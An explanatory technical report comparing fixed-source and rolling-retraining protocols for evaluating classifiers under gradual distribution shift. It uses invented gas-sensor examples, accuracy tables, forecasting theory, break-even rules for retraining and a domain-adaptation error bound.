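# Fixed source training and rolling retraining: two ways to evaluate classifiers under gradual distribution shift

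## Classifiers, batches and slow change in the data

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. It learns from labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct category someone has already recorded. After those examples are collected, spammers change their wording, hospitals see different patients and instruments wear out, so a good score on the original data may be a poor guide to how well the classifier will work next year. To study how a classifier copes with slow change, researchers mostly either train it once and test it on later data, or keep retraining it as new data come in. The two tests can produce very different scores on the same data, and a method that ranks first in one may not rank first in the other.

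### Accuracy on held-out data

Suppose a gas sensor gives a single number for each air sample. Technicians expose it to ethanol and acetone and record each reading with the gas that produced it. The reading is the input and the name of the gas is the label. Ethanol readings are spread evenly between 37 and 43, and acetone readings between 57 and 63. Almost any learning method will find a workable rule, such as a cut-off at 50, halfway between the two averages, with lower readings classified as ethanol and higher ones as acetone. The numbers are invented, and real devices carry many sensors, but one number is enough to see what goes wrong later.

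The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right:

accuracy = number of correct predictions ÷ number of predictions

A classifier that identifies the right gas for 184 of 200 readings has an accuracy of 92%. Whether that is good depends partly on the mix of classes. If 160 of the 200 readings came from ethanol, a program that always output "ethanol" would have an accuracy of 80%.

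A program could score perfectly on the examples it learned from by storing them in a lookup table, so researchers hold some examples back, train the classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division into training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The simplest way to divide the data is to shuffle all the examples and set aside a random fifth. This method assumes that the examples are independent and all come from the same probability distribution, meaning the same pattern of how often each combination of input and label occurs. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) states this assumption and gives data recorded over time as an example where independence fails.

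### What a random split hides

Now let the sensor age. Every month, all its readings creep up by 4 units, whichever gas it samples. Call the labelled examples collected in one period a batch, and number the batches in order of time. (In the training of neural networks "batch" also means a handful of examples that the program processes together, which is a different thing.) With equal numbers of the two gases in each batch, the cut-off at 50 that worked perfectly in batch 1 fares like this:

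| Batch | Ethanol readings | Acetone readings | Accuracy of the cut-off at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37–43 | 57–63 | 100% |
| 2 | 41–47 | 61–67 | 100% |
| 3 | 45–51 | 65–71 | 92% |
| 4 | 49–55 | 69–75 | 58% |
| 5 | 53–59 | 73–79 | 50% |
| 6 | 57–63 | 77–83 | 50% |

Technicians who pooled all six batches, shuffled them and held out a random fifth would notice very little of this. In the pooled data the halfway cut-off is 60, and it classifies about 92% of the held-out readings correctly. It misclassifies only the lower acetone readings of batch 1 and the higher ethanol readings of batch 6. In batch 7, ethanol reads between 61 and 67, so every ethanol reading is on the wrong side of the cut-off and accuracy drops to 50%. The 92% was accurate for the months already on record. Shuffling had put readings from every stage of the sensor's ageing up to then into the training set, so no test reading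 came from a stage that was missing from training.

The same thing happens with real measurements. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared the two ways of splitting on second-by-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. The task was to predict fuel use, which is a number rather than a category, but the same logic applies. Under a random split, nearly every test observation had its neighbours in time in the training set. When the test set was instead the last fifth of the records, the ranking of two families of models reversed. For models built from decision trees, training and test scores agreed closely under the random split but diverged sharply under the split by time.

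A second case also comes from gas sensors. In *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect diseases from breath samples of 1,234 patients, collected over 13 weeks with an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors. They scored ten methods by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC of all ten was 0.05 to 0.12 lower when training and test samples came from different weeks. Sensor drift probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The tuberculosis patients all came from the last two weeks, at a second hospital, so under a random split any part of the signal that reveals the week also helps predict the diagnosis. The test weeks also weren't always later than the training weeks; for diabetes, they were the first three. The experiment therefore measures how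 much AUC drops when training and test data are separated in time, which is close to, but not the same as, the drop when predicting future data.

The amount by which a random split overstates a classifier's performance also varies from one period to another. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict whether a user will click, and found that their AUC was about 0.014 higher on a random split than on the nearest later data. With another starting date, the two scores differed by less than 0.001, in either direction. So no fixed correction would turn a random-split score into a forecast of later performance.

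### Three kinds of change

A distribution of inputs and labels can change in several ways, three of which have names in the literature. *Covariate shift* is a change in how often each input occurs, while the label for any given input stays the same. *Label shift* is a change in how common the classes are, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Concept drift* is a change in which label goes with a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, defines all three similarly, as do Holzinger and Colletti (2026) in *Drift Happens*.

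Label shift would affect the gas sensor data if, for example, a factory switched solvents and ethanol rose from half of the samples to four in five. The sensor would still respond to each gas as it did before.

As the sensor ages, a series of covariate shifts adds up to concept drift. The readings move between batch 1 and batch 2, but any reading that occurs in both batches still indicates the same gas. For example, 42 indicates ethanol in both, and 62 indicates acetone. By the definitions above, this is covariate shift, and so is every other step in the table. Between batch 1 and batch 6, however, a reading of 60 changes from indicating acetone to indicating ethanol. This is concept drift, and no rule that uses only the reading can classify both batches correctly.

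Some researchers would describe the case differently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, classify problems by the direction of cause. They use the term covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, they call a change in the inputs that each class produces concept shift, provided the proportions of the classes stay the same. A gas causes its reading, so by their definition the ageing sensor is a case of concept shift from the first month. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that the causal condition is useful, because in many real tasks the causes run in both directions and many learning methods use only correlations anyway. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020),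 in *Learning under Concept Drift*, call any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels concept drift, which would include label shift. The narrow sense is more useful for thinking about old classifiers because it identifies the change that makes a once-correct rule wrong, so this report uses "concept drift" in that sense from here on.

Concept drift can be invisible without labels, which matters for testing. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an extreme case. If all cats became "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", the photographs would look exactly as before. An ageing sensor is easier to notice because its readings change. But the readings would also change if the factory started to release stronger vapours, so someone has to check the sensor against a known gas to tell the two causes apart.

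### Gradual, sudden and recurring drift

Changes also differ in timing. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, which causes sudden drift. In another of their examples, a sensor slowly wears out and the change passes through many intermediate stages. Drift can also recur, as it does with the seasons, a common example that also appears in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026). One device may show all of these patterns. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, attribute the drift of gas sensors to ageing, contamination and variations in the environment. A sensor that responds to humidity might read high every summer and recover every winter while it slowly wears out.

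Researchers define "gradual" drift differently. Gama and colleagues call slow, continuous change "incremental" and use "gradual" for a period in which the old and new states alternate until the new one replaces the old. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) keeps this distinction, but *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) treats the two as the same. Webb and colleagues define gradual drift by a limit on how far the distribution may move in a given time. This definition is the most convenient for data in batches, where drift is gradual if the change from each batch to the next is small, however large the total change.

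Whether a shift is small depends on how it is measured. Imagine a plant with a hundred sensors that replaces one a week. The overall pattern of readings hardly changes each week, but each reading that does change jumps a long way. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, measure drift by how far individual data points have to move, and by that standard slowly mixing in new data is a large shift. In their method, a classifier labels each new batch itself and then retrains on those labels. In their experiments, this took advantage of gradual drift when the points themselves moved slowly, but didn't help when new data gradually replaced old data.

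Small steps can add up to a large change, but they do not always. Webb and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between the starting and ending distributions, from its path length, which is the total movement in between. The ageing sensor drifts steadily upwards, so five steps of 4 units put it 20 units from where it began. A sensor that drifted up 4 units a month until midsummer and back down until midwinter would also move a long way in total, but it would finish where it started.

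When the steps do add up, a classifier with no errors on the first distribution may get every example wrong two steps later. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when each step is small and every distribution has a classifier that makes no errors on it. The sensor in the table is less affected because only ethanol ever crosses the cut-off.

### Two protocols

Researchers train a classifier on one set of data, the source, and test it on later data, the target. The terms come from domain adaptation, a family of methods that use target data, often without labels, to adjust a classifier from source to target. When the source and target are single batches, the lag is the number of batches from source to target, so a classifier trained on batch 1 and tested on batch 4 has a lag of 3.

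In the fixed-source protocol, researchers train a classifier on batch 1 and test it, unchanged, on every later batch. In the rolling protocol, they train a new classifier on each batch alone and test it on the next batch.

The fixed-source protocol measures how long a classifier lasts without retraining, and the lag between its training and test batches grows by one with every test. The rolling protocol measures how well a classifier retrained on the last batch does on the next one, so its lag is always one. Both take their scores from a single accuracy table, which has an entry for every pair of training batch and test batch. The maker of a sealed gas alarm that nobody will recalibrate for ten years needs the fixed-source results, while a laboratory that runs reference gases through its instrument every month has more use for the rolling results.

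Published evaluations often use variants of these two protocols. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five datasets that change over time, includes a variant of each. Its fixed split trains a model on all data up to a certain date and tests it on all later data, so the source spans many periods. Yao, Choi and colleagues recommend this split as simple and quick. The benchmark's stream evaluation imitates teams that update their models often. It tests a model at each point in time on the next few periods, and so includes lags greater than one.

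## What each protocol measures

In the accuracy table, the entry A[s,t] is the accuracy on batch t of the classifier trained on batch s. Suppose a laboratory has filled in such a table for four batches of gas readings, with these invented percentages:

| Trained on | Tested on batch 1 | Tested on batch 2 | Tested on batch 3 | Tested on batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 96 | 90 | 74 | 65 |
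| Batch 2 | 89 | 95 | 81 | 78 |
| Batch 3 | 76 | 84 | 85 | 88 |
| Batch 4 | 66 | 77 | 80 | 94 |

The diagonal holds the same-period accuracies, A[t,t], which the laboratory measures on examples it kept out of training. They give a rough idea of how hard each batch is. Batch 3 looks harder than the rest, because even the classifier trained on it gets only 85% right. The entries below the diagonal are from tests on data older than the training data, and neither protocol uses them.

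The fixed-source protocol uses a single classifier and produces the first row of A, except the diagonal entry: A[1,2], A[1,3], A[1,4] and so on. The rolling protocol uses a new classifier for every test and produces the entries just above the diagonal: A[1,2], A[2,3], A[3,4] and so on.

In the example, the fixed-source scores are 90, 74 and 65, with an average of 76.3. The rolling scores are 90, 81 and 88, with an average of 86.3. Both protocols begin by training on batch 1 and testing on batch 2, so they share the first score, A[1,2], though separate runs may differ slightly if training involves random choices. With only two batches the protocols are identical, and in a short series the shared score makes up a large part of both averages. From batch 3 on, the protocols train on different data. The scores of 65 and 88 for batch 4 come from the same test examples, so the training data accounts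 for the gap.

With T batches, the matrix has T(T−1)/2 entries above the diagonal, and the two protocols together use 2T−3 of them. In the example they leave out only A[2,4], but with ten batches they use 17 of the 45 entries.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, built tables of this kind from photographs that people uploaded between 2004 and 2014. They call the average of the entries just above the diagonal "next-domain accuracy". Most of their methods carry a model over from one batch to the next and update it, whereas the rolling protocol trains a new classifier from scratch each time. To measure the diagonal, they had to hold out 30% of every batch, and one method then scored 75.7% on the following batch, compared with 78.8% when it was trained on whole batches. Entries above the diagonal need no held-out examples, because a batch can be used to test one classifier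 and then to train the next. To compare entries across the whole table, a laboratory should therefore train every classifier on the same share of its batch.

### One model or a way of making models

A fixed-source score measures one trained model, with a particular cut-off or set of network weights. A rolling average over ten batches covers nine models, each of which the laboratory tests once and discards. It therefore measures the procedure that produced all nine, which consists of the learning method, its settings and the decision to train only on the latest batch.

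Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, make the same distinction for data without drift. They define a model's risk as its expected loss on a new example, and an algorithm's risk as the average risk of the models it would produce from all the training sets of a given size that it might have received. They point out that researchers often write that an algorithm such as logistic regression performs well on a problem after testing only a single model it produced.

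A small example shows how far apart the two can be. A technician wants to predict the error in an instrument's next reading. The errors are independent, with an average of 2 units and a variance of 100, but the technician doesn't know this. One method always predicts an error of 0. Another predicts the average of the last n errors. Their expected squared errors are:

always 0: 100 + 2² = 104

average of the last n: 100 + 100/n

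The second method uses the better model, since the instrument does have a constant offset. But with n = 10 readings, its expected squared error is 110, which is higher than the first method's. The two methods tie at n = 25, and at n = 100 the second has the lower error, 101. Whether estimating the offset is a good method therefore depends on the number of readings.

Now suppose the technician computes the average once, from ten errors, and keeps using the result. If the result is m, the expected squared error from then on is 100 + (m − 2)². A lucky set of ten might give m = 2.5 and an expected squared error of 100.25, while an unlucky set might give m = 7 and 125. A fixed-source test measures the error for the one set the technician happened to get. In a rolling test, which uses a new set of ten each time, the average squared error would approach 110 over a long enough run.

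### The argument from forecasting

Economists have tested forecasts in both ways for decades. West and McCracken's *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (1995) describes three schemes. In the fixed scheme, a forecaster estimates a model's parameters once, from the first R observations, and uses them for every later forecast. In the rolling scheme, the forecaster re-estimates them before each forecast from the latest R observations. In the recursive scheme, the forecaster re-estimates them from all the observations so far. The fixed and rolling schemes correspond to the fixed-source and rolling protocols, except that the window usually moves by one observation in the rolling scheme and by a whole batch in the rolling protocol.

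Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016) write in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* that the choice between the schemes is more often than not "entirely arbitrary". They also report that West (2006), in *Forecast Evaluation*, favours fixed parameters when a test cannot account for re-estimation, and a rolling window when the series may contain breaks.

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, treat the choice as part of what a test should evaluate. Their 2003 working paper of the same title gives the reasoning at more length. It runs roughly as follows:

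1. A forecaster who compares two methods wants to know which will give better forecasts from now on.
2. The forecaster doesn't know the true parameters of either model and has to estimate them from limited data, so the forecasts contain estimation error.
3. The size of that error depends on the estimation procedure and on which data go into it. If the true parameters change over time, old data can make the estimates worse.
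4. The quality of future forecasts therefore depends on the model, the estimation procedure and the training window together.
5. So a test for choosing between methods should evaluate all of these together, as one "forecasting method".

The first premise is the most debatable. Kenneth West's earlier framework, published in 1996, compares the accuracy that models would have at their true parameters. In the technician's example, the comparison is 104 against 100, so the model with an offset wins for any n. If the true offset were 0, the models would tie, even though estimating a nonexistent offset makes the actual forecasts worse. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, call accuracy at the true parameters population-level predictive ability and accuracy at the estimated parameters finite-sample predictive ability. Population-level ability is the right measure for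 finding out whether the instrument has an offset, but someone who must predict an eleventh reading from ten past ones should use finite-sample ability. A laboratory that recalibrates every month is in much the same position as that forecaster.

The third premise matters most when data drift. Giacomini and White think it implausible that economic relationships stay the same from one year to the next. Some of the changes they describe resemble sensor drift. Even if the economy did not change, statistical agencies would change their definitions, budgets and staff, which would alter the published figures. This is why they favour estimators that discard old observations. Their theory requires an upper limit on the length of the window, which excludes the recursive scheme.

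The general argument, though, supports testing whatever the user is going to do, including training once and leaving the classifier alone. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) treat training once as one such option in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*. They compared a train-once baseline with five updating strategies on data to which they had added artificial drift. Retraining on a moving window often gave the most accurate predictions, but it needed many labels and a lot of computing. In such a comparison, the train-once score shows how much updating helps.

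Other economists have criticised the test that Giacomini and White built on their argument. Its null hypothesis, the claim it is meant to refute, is that two methods have the same expected loss at every moment, given everything known at that moment. Giacomini and White show that, with squared errors, this holds only if the two forecasts are identical or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) examine this condition in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, and McCracken (2020) shows in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* that it can hold but is very unlikely to. If the null hypothesis is almost never true, we learn little by rejecting it. This is a problem with testing for an exact tie, and it doesn't weaken the case for evaluating the whole method.

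### The objection that users run models

One could object that a hospital runs a particular classifier, not a training procedure, and that classifier's mistakes harm its patients regardless of how other classifiers perform on average. On this view, the fixed-source score measures an actual classifier, while the rolling score is an average over models that have already been discarded.

If the hospital will never replace its classifier, the objection is correct. Luo and Barber likewise think that an analyst about to deploy a model may care more about the model than the algorithm. But if the hospital retrains every month, the classifiers it will use next year don't exist yet, so nobody can test them. Today it can choose the procedure that will produce them, and the procedure's record on past months is the most direct evidence available. A researcher who recommends a learning method to other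 hospitals is in a similar position, since each hospital will use the method to train a classifier on its own patients.

A retraining procedure with a good average score can still produce a bad model in a given month, so the rolling score doesn't guarantee that the classifier now in use is good. Held-out examples from that month would show whether the model had learned badly, but not how it will do on next month's patients.

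Procedures are also harder to evaluate than models. A reasonably large held-out set is enough to evaluate one trained model. For procedures, Luo and Barber consider tests that can run an algorithm any number of times but have no access to its internal workings. They prove that any such test provides little information about the algorithm's performance with n training examples unless the total number of examples is many times n. Ten batches of equal size contain only ten times as many examples as one training set. The theorem also assumes that all the examples come from one distribution. With drift, every rolling score comes from a different pair of distributions, which does not make the task easier. A one-point advantage in the rolling average over nine tests is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, especially if most of the advantage comes from one or two batches.

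This problem is worse when researchers use the fixed-source protocol to rank learning methods. Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems*, for example, describe gas sensor drift as a mismatch between batch 1, the source, and all the later batches, the targets. A method that beats another in this set-up has done so with only one source batch. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds changes the starting weights but not the source batch. A better repetition would be to train on batch 2 and test on batches 3, 4 and so on, which fills the second row of the accuracy table.

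### Longer windows, longer lags and single examples

The rolling protocol has several close variants, and researchers don't always make clear which one they used. In the *expanding-window protocol*, they train on all the batches before t and test on batch t, as in the recursive scheme. In a *sliding-window protocol*, they train on the last W batches; with W = 1, this is the rolling protocol. They can also train on a single batch and test two or more batches ahead.

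The next table shows how much these choices can affect accuracy for the ageing sensor, whose readings rise by 4 units a month. The figures are percentages of correct predictions. In every row, the cut-off is halfway between the average ethanol reading and the average acetone reading in the training data.

| Protocol | Training data for the test on batch t | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Batch 6 |
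|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-source | Batch 1 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Rolling | Batch t−1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lag of two | Batch t−2 | – | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Sliding window, W = 3 | Batches t−3 to t−1 | – | – | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Expanding window | Batches 1 to t−1 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 75 | 58 |

The expanding window does badly here because the old readings lower its cut-off. Before the test on batch 6, its cut-off is only 58, while the rolling cut-off is 66. Ethanol now reads between 57 and 63, so the expanding window misclassifies most of it. This example is the worst case for keeping old data, because one batch is enough to learn the rule exactly. When data are scarce, the extra examples may be worth keeping. Brooks and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which recursive forecasts almost always had lower mean squared errors than forecasts with fixed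 parameters.

Expanding-window scores don't appear in the accuracy table A[s,t], because their training data span several batches. Holzinger and Colletti use a similar table for them, the temporal drift matrix, in which row s holds the scores of a model trained on everything up to period s. The lag-two scores do appear in the accuracy table, one diagonal further from the main diagonal than the rolling scores, and the stream evaluation that Yao and colleagues propose averages over several such diagonals. A laboratory that could recalibrate only every second month would use the entries A[1,2], A[1,3], A[3,4], A[3,5] and so on. Such schedules range from rolling retraining, which retrains before every test, to fixed source training, which never retrains.

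Batches can also be single examples. In *prequential evaluation*, or test-then-train, a program predicts each example's label, receives the true label, scores the prediction and then trains on the example. Its accuracy is the share of predictions so far that were right. No example contributes to its own prediction, so no separate test set is necessary. The statistician Philip Dawid presented the approach in 1984, and his later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains the name as a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid says the method assesses a "forecasting system", which is again a procedure and not one fixed model.

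Prequential and rolling scores can differ even when the learning method is the same. With monthly batches, the rolling protocol tests a reading from the last day of March with a classifier trained on no data from after the end of February. In prequential evaluation, the same classifier would already have learned from the earlier March readings. Prequential programs also usually update an existing model, which may still reflect much older data, while the rolling protocol discards everything but the last batch.

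### Claims about the future

A fixed-source score estimates how accurate a classifier will be several periods later if it is not updated. In the four-batch example, the classifier trained on batch 1 was right 65% of the time three batches later, so someone planning to leave a similar classifier unchanged for three periods has reason to expect similar accuracy. How reliable this estimate is depends on how typical batch 1 was. The table has scores from two starting batches at a lag of two (74% and 78%) but from only one at a lag of three, so it cannot show how much accuracy at that lag varies with the starting batch.

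Fixed-source evaluation also cannot measure accuracy at lags longer than the data cover. Three years of records cannot show how a gas alarm will perform in its tenth year without an assumption about the drift, such as that it continues at the same rate or recurs with the seasons. It is better to report accuracy at each lag than to average the fixed-source scores. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on how long the researchers collected data. In one of the tables that Lin and colleagues computed, accuracy falls from about 90% on the first batch to 82% on the tenth, and the same classifier would have a higher average over the first five batches than over all ten.

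A rolling score estimates accuracy in the next period for someone who keeps retraining and gets the last batch's labels in time to do so. Because the lag is always one batch, the average measures the same thing as more batches are added, provided that the drift between consecutive batches stays about the same size. It does not measure how long a single classifier will stay accurate. In the ageing sensor example, rolling accuracy is 100% every month, but if the technician stopped recalibrating, accuracy would fall to 50% within four months.

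For the same reason, a rolling score of 86% in one paper and a fixed-source score of 76% in another are not evidence that the first paper's learning method is better. In the four-batch example, both scores came from the same method and data.

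## How drift speed and batch size decide which score is higher

The gap between the two scores depends mainly on how far the data move between batches and how many examples each batch contains. We can calculate both effects by hand in a model with one measurement and two overlapping classes.

### A moving threshold

Suppose two classes are equally common and each example has a single measurement. Within each class, the measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the class means are c − 1 and c + 1. Unlike the ethanol and acetone readings, these classes overlap, so no rule gets every example right. The best rule is a threshold at c, halfway between the means. Its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

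Now let c rise by δ with every batch. A threshold from an earlier batch is then too low by some distance d. It correctly classifies a share Φ(1 + d) of the upper class, which is more than before, but only Φ(1 − d) of the lower class. On average:

accuracy = ½[Φ(1 + d) + Φ(1 − d)]

Kuncheva and Žliobaitė, in *On the Window Size for Classification in Changing Environments*, use the same formula for a sudden shift. Here the drift is steady, so a classifier trained k batches earlier has d = kδ, provided its batch was large enough to fix the threshold precisely. With δ = 0.2 and ten batches, the accuracies in per cent are:

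| Test batch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-source | 83.7 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 70.3 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 73.1 |
| Rolling | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 |

The rolling classifier is always one batch behind, so its accuracy is about half a point below that of the best possible threshold. The fixed-source classifier loses almost 24 points by the last batch. A classifier trained on an expanding window would fall between the two. When it is tested on batch 10, its training batches are five batches old on average, so its threshold is off by 1.0 and its accuracy is 73.9%.

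The losses are so unequal because accuracy is nearly flat around the best threshold and drops faster farther from it. For small d, the loss is about 0.121d², where the constant is half the height of the normal curve one standard deviation from its mean. A threshold three steps behind therefore loses about nine times as much accuracy as a threshold one step behind. The approximation overstates large losses, since accuracy in this model never drops below 50%. Because small lags lose so little accuracy, slow drift can go unnoticed in a short series. With δ = 0.05, the rolling average over the same ten batches is 84.1% and the fixed-source average is 83.2%.

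The ranking of methods can also differ between the two protocols. A competing method could ignore the drifting measurement and use a weaker one that never drifts, with an accuracy of 80% on every batch. When δ = 0.2, the threshold method beats it under the rolling protocol, with 83.7%, but loses to it under the fixed-source protocol, with 73.1%. The order under the fixed-source protocol also depends on the length of the series. The threshold method is ahead over the first four test batches, with an average of 80.8%, but falls behind when a fifth lowers its average to 79.4%.

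This assumes that c keeps moving in one direction. If c alternated between 0 and 0.2, the classifier from batch 1 would have the perfect threshold for every odd-numbered batch, while the rolling classifier's threshold would be off by 0.2 on every batch. Fixed-source would then score slightly higher, even though the data would move just as far between consecutive batches.

### Sampling error and the break-even rule

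Real batches are finite, so a classifier's threshold is also wrong by chance. Suppose a laboratory sets the threshold midway between the two class means in its training data, with n examples per class. Each estimated mean has variance 1/n, so the midpoint has variance ¼(1/n + 1/n) = 1/(2n). The average squared error of the threshold is the squared drift plus this variance, which gives:

expected loss ≈ 0.121 × (d² + 1/(2n))

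With ten examples per class and no drift, the expected loss is 0.6 of a point.

Retraining swaps an old threshold for a fresh one, which helps against drift but may hurt if the latest batch is small. At lag k, the old classifier has an average squared error of k²δ² + 1/(2n_old). A new classifier, trained on the previous batch, has δ² + 1/(2n_new). Retraining therefore gives the higher expected accuracy only if

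(k² − 1)δ² > ½(1/n_new − 1/n_old)

With δ = 0.1, 100 examples per class in the old batch and ten in the new one, the right-hand side is 0.045. At lag 2 the left-hand side is 0.03, so the old classifier has the higher expected accuracy, 83.6% against 83.4%. At lag 3 the left-hand side is 0.08, and the old classifier has the lower expected accuracy, 83.0% against 83.4%. These differences are too small to detect in one test batch of 20 examples, where a single example changes accuracy by five percentage points.

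If all batches are the same size, the right-hand side is zero and retraining scores higher from lag 2 onwards, however slow the drift. So when a fixed-source classifier beats a rolling one at longer lags, the likely reasons are a small recent batch, drift that has reversed direction, or chance. The rule also changes if the drift is random. If c moves up or down at random by 0.1 each time, its expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to k rather than k². The left-hand side becomes (k − 1)δ², and in the same example the old classifier scores higher until lag 5.

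A similar rule exists for sudden drift. Žliobaitė and Kuncheva (2010), in *Theoretical Window Size for Classification in the Presence of Sudden Concept Drift*, ask how many new examples a laboratory should collect after an abrupt change before it replaces its old classifier. Their answer is:

number of examples = sampling-loss constant ÷ (old classifier's error − new classifier's eventual error)

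In the moving-threshold model, the sampling-loss constant is 0.0605. After a small sudden shift of D, the old classifier's extra error is 0.121D², so the switch to a new classifier should come at 1/(2D²) examples per class, which is 50 for a shift of 0.1 and about three for a shift of 0.4. In one of Žliobaitė and Kuncheva's examples, which has five measurements, the old classifier remains better for the first 42 new examples.

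The rule was also tested on six datasets with abrupt changes. On US congressional voting records, with drift created by swapping features, a classifier that was never updated had an error of 15.0%. Discarding the old classifier at once reduced this to 12.7%, and switching at the calculated point reduced it to 11.2%. Switching at once was better on one artificial dataset, where the old and new labelling rules were very different and the labels had no noise. The rule had some advantage in these experiments because the program was given the time of each change.

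The rule counts only accuracy. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), which treats the timing of retraining as a decision problem, points out that a new model also costs money and usually carries more risk when deployed. A team might therefore reasonably keep an old classifier for some time after the break-even point.

### How many batches to keep

A laboratory with small batches does not have to choose between one old batch and one new one. It can use a sliding window of W batches. In the model, such a window is on average (W + 1)/2 batches out of date, and its W batches reduce the sampling variance to 1/(2nW). The average squared error of the threshold is

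((W + 1)/2)² δ² + 1/(2nW)

With δ = 0.1 and n = 10, this comes to 0.060 for one batch, 0.048 for two and 0.057 for three, so two batches are best. Comparing W = 1 with W = 2 shows that the rolling protocol's one-batch window is best when nδ² is greater than 0.2. Below that, the rolling score understates what a laboratory could achieve by keeping a little more data.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of linear models that learn a series of drifting tasks. As the drift grew and each task lasted longer, the best window shrank towards a single task. Older tasks add less when each task has more training examples.

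Researchers can often choose the length of a batch, and changing it changes n and δ together. Suppose one-month batches have δ = 0.1 and n = 10. Two-month batches would have about twice as many examples and twice the drift between batches, and half-month batches would have about half of each. Ignoring movement within a batch, the expected rolling accuracy is 82.9% for half-month, 83.4% for one-month and 83.3% for two-month batches. A rolling score therefore depends on the retraining interval, even though the lag is always one batch.

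### A bound for the classifier that never changes

The moving threshold has a known distribution and a known drift. Learning theory tries to say something without either, by proving upper limits on a classifier's error. For a classifier that learns from one distribution and then has to work on another, the best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for estimating the distance from finite samples, it reads:

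target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

The distance depends only on the inputs. Any two classifiers of the kind under study disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and half the distance is the largest difference between those two shares for any such pair. Two thresholds disagree on the readings between them, so for the moving threshold, half the distance is the largest change from source to target in the share of readings in any interval. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier can reach.

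The proof is short. Let h be the classifier in use and h* the one that achieves the joint error.

1. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of examples on which h and h* disagree.
2. This share differs from the corresponding share on the source by at most half the distance.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share is at most the sum of their source errors.

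Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the distance, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

For the moving threshold with δ = 0.2 it is possible to calculate every term. The figures are percentages:

| Lag | Source error | Half the distance | Joint error λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 52.7 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 77.6 | 26.1 |
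| 9 | 15.9 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 107.9 | 39.5 |

The bound holds in every row but is too loose to be useful as a forecast. At lag 1 it guarantees an accuracy of only 47%, for a classifier that achieves 84%. At lag 9 the bound on the error rate exceeds 100%. Most of the slack at lag 1 is unrelated to drift, because even if the two batches had identical distributions, λ would be twice the unavoidable error of 15.9% and the error bound would be 47.6%.

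The split into terms is still informative. Researchers can estimate the distance without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the distance. Researchers cannot estimate λ without target labels. In the earlier example where cats and dogs swap labels, the distance would be zero, but any classifier that was right about an image before the swap would be wrong about it afterwards, so λ would be 100%. A researcher with enough target labels to estimate λ can measure the target error directly.

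Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training on one type of product and classifying reviews of another as positive or negative. For books and DVDs as sources, the distance alone was well above ½, and they did not present the bound as a substitute for the true error. But the bound had a similar shape to the measured error, and more distant sources led to more mistakes.

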